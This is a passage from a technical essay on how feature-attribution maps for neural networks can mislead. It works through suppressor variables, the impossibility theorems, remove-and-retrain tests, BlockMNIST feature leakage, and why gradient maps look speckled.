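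Brain researchers still use the correction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a study of the brain's magnetic fields, applies it because raw weights often fall on sources that carry no relevant signal and only help cancel correlated noise.

### A suppressor in a nonlinear model

A network's gradient changes from input to input, so no single set of weights is available to correct. Gjølbye and colleagues show the trouble with three features built from independent, normally distributed quantities s₁, s₂ and *d*:

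x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d, with label y = sign(s₁s₂)

The label is 1 if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign and −1 if they differ. The best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), since the first bracket equals s₁ and the second equals s₂. The sign function jumps, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. By the product rule, the gradient is then a positive multiple of

(x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, (x₁ − x₃) − (x₂ + x₃)) = (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂)

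The suppressor x₃ appears in both brackets. Raising it alone lowers the classifier's estimate of s₁ and raises its estimate of s₂, and the two effects cancel only if s₁ = s₂. At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is proportional to (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor gets the highest score.

PatternLocal, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues propose, applies the pattern correction separately around each input:

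1. It fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near the input. This can be the gradient or the result of LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.
2. It gathers training data and gives more weight to examples closer to the input.
3. It computes the weighted covariance between each feature and the linear model's output, and divides by the output's variance plus a small constant for stability.

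The second step uses real data so that the covariance reflects how features actually vary together. The third step uses the linear model's output instead of the true label because regressing on the label would describe the task rather than the network.

In the three-feature example, the gradient w always satisfies w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0, so the covariance of x₃ with the linear model's output, σ_d²(w₁ − w₂ + w₃), is zero. The corrected scores are therefore proportional to (w₁, w₂, 0). This derivation uses the covariances of the whole data set. If the method instead uses only examples very close to the input, the correction returns the gradient almost unchanged, because those examples scatter about equally in every direction.

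Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on a fully connected network with four hidden layers and at least 90% accuracy. The images came from XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of simple shapes in noise, where the informative pixels are known. PatternLocal beat all the other methods on the two nonlinear tasks, except when the shapes moved and rotated and the noise was correlated. In that case, it did no better than edge-detection filters, which don't use the network at all, and sometimes did worse.

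One weakness of the comparison is that Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods' settings against masks that showed the right answer, which someone explaining a real network wouldn't have. They used 200 tuning trials for each task and noise level. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while the plain gradient had none.

For a convolutional network, they used brain scans with artificial lesions and scored groups of neighbouring pixels. They measured how far a map's weight would have to move to match the lesions and what share of the weight lay outside them, with lower values being better for both.

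| Method | Distance, whole map | Share outside, whole map | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

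Over the whole map, PatternLocal did worse than every method except LIME. When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only the highest scores, which they consider more realistic, PatternLocal had the smallest distance. Even then, integrated gradients put less weight outside the lesions on average, though its results varied widely between images. Their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods is too strong for these scans.

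### Is a score on a suppressor a mistake?

Haufe and colleagues regard importance assigned to a suppressor as a false positive. They propose that an attribution method should have the "statistical association property", meaning that it assigns importance to a feature only if the feature is associated with the target. Gradients, LRP and integrated gradients all lack this property. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the scores of common methods for a two-feature problem to determine which methods assign importance to the suppressor.

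Their argument is based on how people use the scores. A doctor who knows that age has no bearing on a disease may reject a sound model when she sees a high score on age. A scientist may report a link that does not exist. An auditor may conclude that a hiring model favours one sex, when the model uses sex only to remove its influence from another feature.

The opposing case is that the model computes with x₂. Deleting x₂ changes the output from *s* to *s* + *d* and makes the predictions worse. A map that left x₂ blank would suggest that it is safe to drop. Haufe and colleagues concede that a developer may want to know every feature the model uses, for instance to prune the rest.

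Much of the disagreement comes from whether "changing a feature" means a change in the world or an edit to the input file. Haufe and colleagues argue that a model which has cancelled a suppressor perfectly is invariant to changes in it. This is true of changes in the world, because if the disturbance grows, x₁ and x₂ grow together and x₁ − x₂ stays the same. But raising x₂ by 1 in the input file and leaving x₁ alone lowers the output by 1. In the medical example, the prediction can stay the same as a patient grows older, but it will change if a clerk types in the wrong age.

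Users of Shapley values, the averages over feature orders mentioned earlier, have a similar disagreement. The interventional version replaces missing features with values drawn independently of the features already present. The conditional version replaces them with values that are likely given those features. Sarpong and Commey report that *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) recommended the interventional version for almost all uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that this version evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right choice depends on the application.

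Attributions that are true to the data still give the suppressor credit, because it improves a prediction that already takes x₁ into account. Take the example with *s* = 2 and *d* = 1, and let both quantities be normally distributed with variance 1. Interventional Shapley values are 3 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. To compute the conditional values, we add the features in each order. Given only x₁ = 3, the expected output is 1.5, and adding x₂ raises it to 2. Given only x₂ = 1, the expected output is 0, and adding x₁ raises it to 2. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives 1.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

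The association property also has a problem. In the three-feature example, x₁ and x₂ are, like the suppressor x₃, each independent of the label, since you can't tell from either one alone whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. By definition, then, a method should give no importance to any of the three features, so PatternLocal also violates this property by giving scores to x₁ and x₂. But x₁ and x₂ together carry some information about the label without x₃, whereas x₃ adds information only when both of the others are known. A workable rule would have to consider features in groups.

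The right reading depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how a broken sensor would affect the predictions, or which columns to drop, needs to know how the model depends on x₂. Someone looking for signs of a disease needs to know which features are associated with it. Loan advice is a mixed case, because changing a suppressor may get the applicant approved without making them any more likely to repay. Neither reading is enough for the hiring audit. The auditor has to find out whether the model exploits the applicant's sex or corrects for it, and that depends on how the data arose.

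If the claim is only that a map shows what the network computes with, a mark on a suppressor is correct. Reading that mark as evidence about the target is a mistake. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that it is hard to say how often this matters in practice. The answer probably differs between fields.

### What a complete set of scores cannot reveal

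Even if we leave the data aside, contribution is not a guide to sensitivity. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) that, for a family of popular methods, we may learn nothing from a feature's score about how the output responds to that feature near the input.

The theorems cover every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values, have both properties. The theorems don't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME.

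The user has to infer from a feature's score how the output would change if that feature moved a limited distance from its present value. A loan applicant might ask whether to raise or lower some figure. A hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis at all.

Two small ReLU networks with one input show why the score can fail:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) and g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

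Both networks output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. With only one feature, completeness forces its score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so at x = 2 the score is 1 for both networks. But around x = 2, *f* has slope 1 and *g* has slope −1, so a user can't tell from the score whether raising *x* would raise or lower the output. Functions that are identical around an input can also get different scores there. The function x − 1 equals *f* wherever *x* is above 1, but its score at x = 2 is 2 because its output at the baseline is −1.

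The general proof likewise fixes any behaviour near the input, then changes the function further away until the score takes any chosen value. A rule that uses only the score to tell any two local behaviours apart has a guaranteed success rate for recognising each one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

They assume that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, as a black baseline does for a bright pixel. They also assume that the set of possible models includes the bent functions, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent.

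The theorems concern every network that someone could build, and training may produce better-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested both of the user's tasks by moving a feature up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, with small ReLU networks, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, where the tests used convolutional networks and individual pixels, every method was close to guessing.

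For small enough changes, the gradient always separates features that affect the output from those that do not. The complete methods lack this guarantee, but the gradient is still not a general remedy. If the model is linear, all the methods recover its behaviour. In other cases, one can change the feature and run the model again.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature, and one wants to detect a change in the output of more than 0.01 as the feature moves by up to 0.05. For one feature, their formula implies that five random trials would catch such a change about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. Ten features that may act together require roughly 20,000 trials. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so one can test each pixel of a digit separately, but not all combinations of 784 pixels.

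The preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a different limit, which applies to strongly correlated features. Networks that predict equally well can rely on such features to different degrees, so an importance ranking that stays the same across training runs cannot be right for all of these networks.

### Faithfulness as prediction

Bilodeau and colleagues in effect judge a map by whether it helps someone predict what will happen when the input changes. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the company Guide Labs on its own model, build a definition of faithfulness on the same idea. One first names a set of interventions, such as deleting a word or a pixel, and a tolerance. The attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

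- Agreement: the change predicted from the scores differs from the observed change by no more than the tolerance.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the altered inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues ask a yes-or-no question and require the answer to hold for every model in a large class, whereas Madsen and colleagues ask for a number and check it on a particular model. Madsen and colleagues' validity condition also requires altered inputs to resemble the training data, a requirement absent from the impossibility theorems.

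In the saturated network from earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1.5, 0.5), how well the scores predict changes in the output depends on the chosen interventions. Setting both features to zero lowers the output by 1, exactly as the integrated gradients scores of 0.75 and 0.25 predict, because completeness guarantees it. Setting only x₁ to zero lowers the output by 0.5, not the predicted 0.75. Setting only x₂ to zero changes nothing, though its score predicts a fall of 0.25. The scores therefore match all three results within a tolerance of 0.25, but only the removal of both features within 0.2. The gradient, (0, 0), predicts the effect of small changes exactly, but its prediction for removing both features is off by 1.

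Madsen and colleagues say that gradient methods fail the agreement condition because people usually care about larger changes than a derivative describes. This is a reasonable objection to how people use gradients, but under Madsen and colleagues' own definition, a gradient can be faithful for small enough interventions.

The definition also does not settle the argument about suppressors. For the model x₁ − x₂, the weights (1, −1) exactly predict the effect of any change, including a change to x₂ alone. If *s* and *d* are normally distributed, the altered input could also occur in the data. The score on the suppressor is therefore faithful by this standard, although Haufe and colleagues would call it a false positive. They consider faithfulness insufficient for the uses they have in mind, and note that the usual tests, which remove a feature and check whether accuracy drops, also give methods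 higher scores for marking suppressors.

The validity condition is harder to meet for maps of digits. A network trained only on complete digits has not learned to handle a 7 that is missing half its stroke, so its response may show how it handles strange images rather than what the stroke contributed. Madsen and colleagues address this by hiding random parts of the input during training, so that the model learns to handle missing parts. A gradient map largely avoids the problem because a tiny change leaves the image almost as it was, but it predicts only the effects of such changes.

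## Maps that highlight where the evidence could have been

People who look at an importance map usually assume the brightest pixels mattered most. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) stated this assumption in a testable form, that features with larger input gradients are more relevant to the model's prediction than features with smaller ones. They ignored the gradient's sign. "Relevant to the prediction" could still mean sensitivity, contribution or association, so whether the assumption holds depends partly on which of these a test measures.

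### Removing pixels and retraining

One test of a map is to erase the pixels it ranks highest and see how far accuracy falls, but the damage alone can lower accuracy, as with the 7 that was missing half its stroke. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, with the average colour. The accuracy of a convolutional network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information had survived.

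Their own test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore has three steps:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A lower accuracy for the new network means that the map was better at finding the informative pixels. On three collections of photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels. A variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them did much better than the random ranking.

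Shah and colleagues adapted ROAR to compare the two ends of a ranking. They kept the top k% of the pixels in each image, set the rest to zero and retrained, then did the same with the bottom k%:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with small gradients were more useful for classification than those with large ones. Shah and colleagues used four image datasets and averaged each score over five runs. The ResNets in the table are deep convolutional networks. Adversarial training means training on images altered by small worst-case changes.

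| Images | Network | Score after standard training | Score after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Positive at every k below 100% | Higher, by roughly 10–30 points at k = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | Fully connected, two hidden layers | No better than random at most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet50 | Negative when k is below 40% | Positive |
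| ImageNet-10 (photographs) | ResNet18 | Negative when k is below 40% | Positive |

The scores rose further when adversarial training allowed larger changes to the images. Three other convolutional designs gave similar results on CIFAR-10. With 20% of the pixels kept, their scores were about −5, 2 and 1 points after standard training, and about 15 after adversarial training. However, an adversarially trained network is a different network, usually less accurate on ordinary images, so its better score does not show that a standard network's map is right.

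For standard fully connected networks, the assumption passed the test on one image collection and failed it on the other. The failure also depends on retraining. When Shah and colleagues gave the masked images to the original networks without retraining, the gradients of the standard fully connected networks passed on both collections. Shah and colleagues distrust this version because masked images are unlike anything the original networks had seen, which is a fair worry when few pixels remain. But this version does test the network that the map is supposed to explain.

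### What a retrained network can show

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the map. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that conclusions drawn from the retrained network may not hold for the original. Shah and colleagues have to assume that both networks learn the same features. To support this assumption, they cite evidence that networks of similar design tend to learn similar classifiers.

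An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to support ROAR shows how this assumption can fail. Their data have 16 features, all of which contain shared noise, but only four carry information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first, and removed features from a linear model in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they started removing the four informative features. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only ROAR correctly exposes the bad ranking.

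But the 12 features are suppressor variables, and accuracy fell because the original model had been using them. The retrained model could use the remaining features to cancel the disturbance. ROAR's result therefore correctly shows where the information about the label lay, but is wrong about which features the original model used. ROAR measures something closer to association than to sensitivity or contribution, as defined earlier.

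Redundancy causes another problem. If many pixels carry the same information, removing some of them doesn't lower the retrained network's accuracy, even if the original network relied on those pixels. Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every feature is positive for one class and negative for the other. No feature is then more informative than any other, so retraining can't be used to distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

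The retrained network may also learn from the shape of the erased area. If the map for an image of a 7 marks the pen stroke, erasing the marked pixels leaves a hole in the shape of a 7, and a new network can predict the label from the hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem and a remedy called ROAD, a 2022 variant of ROAR that makes the hole harder to detect by filling it with noisy values estimated from the rest of the image. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes ROAD among its tests for this reason. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the erased areas with random noise instead of zeros. This makes it less likely that the zeros caused the results, but a patch of noise can also have a visible outline.

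A further objection is that the test results may depend on how the erased pixels are arranged. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. This is probably because scattered gaps are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels than a solid gap is. Networks retrained on bird photographs were 71% accurate with a random half of the pixels missing, but 28% accurate when the missing half formed a single rectangle.

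Song and colleagues also give an example with two features in which the label is a copy of the first. A map that always ranks the first feature highest gets the best possible ROAR score, even though it would be the same for any network.

They did not test DiffROAR, which is probably less affected by blurring because it compares two parts of the same map. A solid patch in a random place would score zero on average. But a map that always ranked the centre of the image first might well score above zero, because photographers tend to put the object there.

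Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, because it separates the loss of information from the disruption caused by a damaged image. This is a good reason to prefer it to erasing pixels without retraining for finding where the information lies, but ROAR doesn't test what one particular network used. Shah and colleagues consider the lack of a known right answer a key shortcoming, so they also built a data set that has one.

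### A digit and a decoy

Each image in BlockMNIST consists of two squares of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One square contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a pattern of straight lines that is the same for both classes. The squares are placed in random order.

A fully connected network and a ResNet18 both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues set every pixel of the null block to zero, almost every prediction stayed the same. A map of the evidence for a prediction should therefore mark the digit and leave the null block empty.

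The gradient maps of both standard networks marked both blocks. Shah and colleagues found the same when the networks had to tell 2 from 4, 3 from 7, or all ten digits apart. After adversarial training, the gradient maps of both kinds of network marked only the digit.

They explain this as feature leakage, in which the map for one image also marks places that carry evidence in other images. In half of the training images, the digit is where this image has its null block. To test this, they made a second data set, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always on top. Gradient maps from standard networks trained on it marked the digit and left the null block nearly empty.

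This control is convincing because the null block contained the same lines as before, so the lines alone can't have attracted the gradient. The difference was that digits no longer appeared in that half of the image. The networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top had also not learned to read digits there. Their accuracy was 100% with the digit on top but about 55% with the digit at the bottom, where guessing would give 50%.

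Shah and colleagues also considered whether the poor maps were left over from the random weights at the start of training. This is unlikely, because on the four datasets used for DiffROAR, the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

The blanking test recorded which class the network predicted, not the logits. A network that is nearly always right may have a large margin between its logits, so the null block could change them without changing the predicted class. The test shows that the null block almost never determines the prediction, but it doesn't quite show that the block has no effect on the logits.

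### The ten-coordinate example

Shah and colleagues also analysed leakage mathematically, on data simple enough to work through by hand. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1, and its sign is the label. The other nine are zero, so the last five numbers never carry any signal.

Let S be the sum of the first five coordinates. Up to a scaling factor, the classifier in their theorem is a fully connected network with just two distinct hidden units:

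f(x) = ReLU(1 + S) − ReLU(1 − S)

If the third coordinate is 1, then S is 1 and the output is 2. If the third coordinate is −1, the output is −2. For any S between −1 and 1, the function is simply 2S, so its gradient is

(2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The inputs in the data lie exactly where one of the two units switches off, so software may return a gradient of 1 instead of 2, but it returns the same value for all five coordinates that can carry evidence. The gradient separates these five from the coordinates that never carry evidence, but it doesn't show which of the five carries the evidence in a given input.

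A fully connected network doesn't have to work like this. Another network gives each of the first five coordinates its own pair of units:

g(x) = the sum, for i from 1 to 5, of ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)

It also outputs 2 or −2, with the right sign, for every input in the data. But a coordinate of zero leaves both of its units inactive. If the third coordinate is 1, the gradient of *g* is

(0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

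So two networks can agree on every input in the data and still have different gradient maps, one with leakage and one without.

Standard training favours *f*. The theorem relies on an earlier result that, as the number of hidden units goes to infinity, training can converge only to a max-margin classifier, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap for weights of a given total size. *f* uses the same two units for all five positions, whereas *g* divides its weights among five pairs of units. For weights of the same total size, the gap for *f* is about six times as wide as for *g*.

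Adversarial training favours something closer to *g*, because *g* is more stable. Changing every coordinate by slightly more than 0.2 can reverse the answer of *f*, while the answer of *g* stays the same under changes of almost 0.4. Shah and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that *g* is the max-margin classifier for adversarial training with changes close to 0.5. This can't be exactly right, because *g* fails at smaller changes than that. When they trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on these data, standard training spread the gradient evenly over the five coordinates, while adversarial training with changes of up to 0.35 concentrated it on the right one.

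The theorem proves that a max-margin classifier with equal gradients exists, but not that it is the only one or that a network of ordinary size will reach it. It also assumes that the data contain very little noise. The experiment with 10,000 units suggests that the result also holds for finite networks, at least on this toy problem.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) provide some theoretical support in *Feature Averaging*. They study networks of finite size with one hidden layer, trained on data in several clusters, each with its own characteristic feature. They prove that gradient descent from small random weights makes each hidden unit respond to an average of the features of several clusters, although a more robust network with one unit for each cluster exists. When such a unit is active, the gradient contains features of clusters the input does not belong to, which amounts to leakage.

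However, the proof does not cover the ten-coordinate data. It assumes that only the first layer is trained and that the features are at right angles to one another, which fails here because 1 and −1 appear in the same position. Li and colleagues also set out to explain vulnerability to small changes in the input, not importance maps.

### Why multiplying by the input does not solve it

Gradient times input gives the right answer in the ten-coordinate example. If the third coordinate is 1, multiplying the gradient of *f* by the input gives

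(0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores. Both methods succeed because every other coordinate is zero, as if the null block were entirely black. In BlockMNIST, however, the null block contains bright lines.

An example with four pixels, two in each block, is enough to show the difference. Let a digit of the first class be (1, 0), a digit of the second class (0, 1) and the null pattern (1, 1). The following model classifies every image correctly, with a positive output for the first class and a negative one for the second:

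h(x) = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₃ − x₄)

An image with a digit from the first class on top and the null pattern below is (1, 0, 1, 1), and the output is 1. The gradient, (1, −1, 1, −1), has the same magnitude at every pixel. Gradient times input gives (1, 0, 1, −1), so each pixel of the null pattern gets a score as large in magnitude as the digit's. Yet blanking the whole null block leaves the output at 1, because the contributions of its two pixels cancel.

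In this example, the signed scores add up to 1 within the digit's block and 0 within the null pattern's block, so summing them by block would reveal the cancellation. A map of absolute values does not show it, and in an ordinary photograph nobody knows in advance which pixels to add together.

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues tested five further methods on BlockMNIST: integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers one small patch at a time and records how the output changes. In standard networks, both fully connected and convolutional, all five marked the null block. When the digit was always on top, all five left the null block unmarked in the fully connected network. The comparison gives sample maps to judge by eye but no score for each method.

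The result for occlusion may seem odd, since occlusion uses no derivatives and blanking the entire null block changes almost no predictions. But half of an uninformative pattern can look like evidence. The four-pixel model behaves the same way. Covering only the last pixel turns the null pattern into a first-class digit and raises the output from 1 to 2, while covering only the third turns it into a second-class digit and lowers the output to 0.

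After adversarial training, the maps of all five methods improved, except those of LRP on the convolutional network. However, the later paper *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) concludes that robustness to adversarial changes is not enough to suppress leakage. It measured leakage on BlockMNIST with integrated gradients, arguing that saturation makes the plain gradient unreliable.

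### Is the gradient wrong?

A defender of gradient maps can reply that these experiments don't show an error. In the network *f*, lowering the first coordinate by 0.1 changes the output exactly as much as lowering the third by 0.1. In BlockMNIST, a network that has learned to read digits in both positions should respond if a digit begins to appear in the null block. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity in both cases.

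Shah and colleagues grant that the behaviour seems natural in hindsight. They object that people use importance maps to find the parts of an image that the prediction depends on, so when a map highlights the null block, people will conclude that the network relied on a meaningless pattern.

The objection is sound, but it concerns gradients as a measure of contribution. The BlockMNIST results refute the belief that a large gradient shows where the evidence is in a given image. The gradient still measures sensitivity, and the leaked marks could even be useful, since they show which other regions the network has learned to use.

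However, the networks *f* and *g* give the same output for every input in the data. Their maps differ only because the networks would respond differently to inputs that never occur there, such as one with signals in two places at once. That difference matters to someone worried about tampering, because *f* is easier to fool, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which of the five coordinates determined the output. Only *g*'s gradient identifies that coordinate.

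## Why the maps of fully connected networks look like noise on images

Leakage explains why a gradient map can mark the wrong block of an image, but not why the map has speckle, where neighbouring pixels get unrelated scores, or dots in corners that no digit reaches. Researchers have proposed several causes of speckle. The cause matters when reading a map, because some speckle reflects what the network learned and some was there before training.

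### The network does not know which pixels are neighbours

Suppose two people train the same design of network on MNIST, and the second person shuffles the 784 pixels of every image in the same way. If she also shuffles the starting weights of the first layer to match, each weight still meets the pixel it would have met before, so every unit computes the same sum in both networks. The outputs and the errors then agree too. For each image, gradient descent changes a first-layer weight by

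−(learning rate) × (error signal at the unit) × (value of the pixel)

so the updates also match, apart from the shuffling. The two networks stay in step to the end of training. The second gives a shuffled 7 the same logits as the first gives the ordinary 7, and its importance map is the first map with the pixels shuffled.

In practice, nobody shuffles the starting weights to match the shuffled pixels, but if the weights are drawn independently from one distribution, a shuffled set is as likely as the original. Shuffling the pixels the same way in every image therefore doesn't change the probability of learning any given function, once the shuffling is undone. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, show that this symmetry holds for fully connected networks of any depth trained with common optimisers such as Adam and the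 usual penalties on the size of the weights. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) states the symmetry as a proposition and traces the proof to a 2004 paper by Ng.

For plain gradient descent with normally distributed starting weights, the symmetry covers every rotation of the 784-dimensional space of images. A rotation can turn each pixel into a mixture of many pixels, so training treats individual pixels no differently from such mixtures. Li, Zhang and Arora illustrate the resulting limitation with a task much like the ten-coordinate example, except that the signal can appear in any position. The rotation symmetry implies that the prediction for a new input depends on the training inputs only through their inner products with it. If the new input has its nonzero entry in a position that no training input used, all these products are zero whatever the entry's sign, and the network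 can do no better than chance.

The symmetry doesn't produce speckle by itself. It means that nothing in the network or the training method favours a map in which neighbours have similar scores, so any smoothness has to come from the data, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. (Training on slightly shifted copies of the images, a common practice, puts some further information about neighbours into the data.)

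Pixels with similar values can still end up with very different weights. Suppose two pixels agree in every training image, and their starting weights to some unit are 0.05 and −0.03. Every update changes both weights by the same amount. If training adds a total of 0.02 to each, they end at 0.07 and −0.01, and the difference between them is still 0.08. The data determine only the sum of the two weights, so their difference remains whatever the random initialization made it.

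### Weights that training never changes

The update rule never changes the first-layer weights of a pixel that is zero in every training image, so they keep their random starting values. About 67 of the 784 pixels in MNIST, mostly in the corners and along the edges, seem to be zero in all 60,000 training images.

To see what such a pixel contributes to the map, let *v* be the list of derivatives of the logit with respect to the sums in the first layer. A pixel's score is the sum of its first-layer weights, each multiplied by the matching entry of *v*. For an unused pixel, these weights are random numbers that had no influence on the rest of training. If the pixel is also black in the image being explained, its score is therefore a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ|v|, where σ is the standard deviation of the starting weights and |v| is the length of *v*. The scores of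 different unused pixels are independent of one another. In this part of the image, the map is noise in the strict statistical sense. (A decision tree can't split on a pixel that never varies, so a random forest gives such a pixel exactly zero.)

Adding up all the updates gives a formula for the whole map. After plain gradient descent,

∇f(x) = W₁(0)ᵀ v + Σₙ cₙxₙ

Here W₁(0) contains the starting weights of the first layer, the xₙ are the training images, and the coefficients cₙ depend on *v*. The first term comes from the random starting weights, and the second is a weighted sum of training images. The formula holds at any depth, but not for optimisers such as Adam, which scale each weight's updates separately.

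The formula shows that training can change the first-layer weights only by adding multiples of training images, so it can't change the weights along any direction at right angles to all of those images. An unused pixel is one such direction, and the difference between two pixels that always agree is another.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove how large the leftover part must be. They study a network with one hidden layer, train only the first-layer weights, and assume that the data leave ℓ of the *d* input directions unused. If *k* of the *m* hidden units are active for an input, the part of the gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

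√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For 67 unused pixels out of 784, with half the units active, the bound is about 0.15 and the probability 98%. In the same setting, the entire gradient has a length of about 0.7 before training.

The images vary very little in many other directions. Melamed and colleagues report that 153 principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, account for 95% of the variance in MNIST. The other 631 directions share the remaining 5%. Their theorem doesn't cover these directions, because it requires zero variance. But in a linear model, gradient descent learns more slowly along directions in which the data vary less, so the weights there may still be close to their starting values when training stops.

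The speckle in the corners accurately shows how sensitive the logit is to those pixels. A faint mark in a blank corner changes the logit as the map predicts. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a single small change confined to the unused directions can reverse the predictions for many inputs. However, this proof needs so many unused directions that, with 784 pixels, it covers only networks with three hidden units or fewer.

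But the speckle doesn't show anything about how the network classifies digits. If we replaced the unused pixels' weights with new random numbers after training, the dots in the corners of the map would change, but the logits for every digit with black corners would stay exactly the same.

Weight decay shrinks every weight, including the unused ones, by a small fraction at each step, so its total effect depends on the length of training. With a learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.0005 and batches of 128 images, an unused weight is at 79% of its starting value after ten passes through MNIST and at about 10% after a hundred. Melamed and colleagues show that a sufficiently strong penalty on large weights, or smaller starting weights, makes the network more robust in the unused directions. Either change should also make the corners of the map fainter.

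If black is coded as −0.5 rather than 0, as in the 2015 experiment with distractor digits, the weights from the unused pixels do change during training. But all the weights from these pixels to a given unit change by the same amount, so the speckle remains, with a uniform shift added to it.

Another common step is to subtract each pixel's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which can make the border much noisier. Suppose a pixel is white in six of the 60,000 images and black in the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.01, so dividing by it multiplies the gradient with respect to the pixel's original grey value by 100. Even a weight that training barely changed can then produce one of the brightest dots on the map.

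### Gradients that change from one image to the next

In a deep network, the gradient may change so quickly between inputs that a map describes the network's behaviour only very close to one image. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using networks with random starting weights. They first built networks with a single input and 200 units in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced input values between −2 and 2. The gradient changed gradually, like a random walk, when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers its values at neighbouring points looked unrelated, like white noise.

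The reason lies in the routes described earlier, which count only if every unit along them is active. Balduzzi and colleagues consider pairs of inputs for which half the units in each layer are active for either input and a quarter are active for both, as if each unit tossed a coin for each input. After *L* layers, a fraction 1/2^L of the routes is active for one input and 1/4^L for both. Since the weights of different routes are uncorrelated, only the shared routes make the two gradients alike, and the correlation between the gradients is

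(1/4^L) / (1/2^L) = 1/2^L

With two layers this is 0.25, and with ten it is about 0.001.

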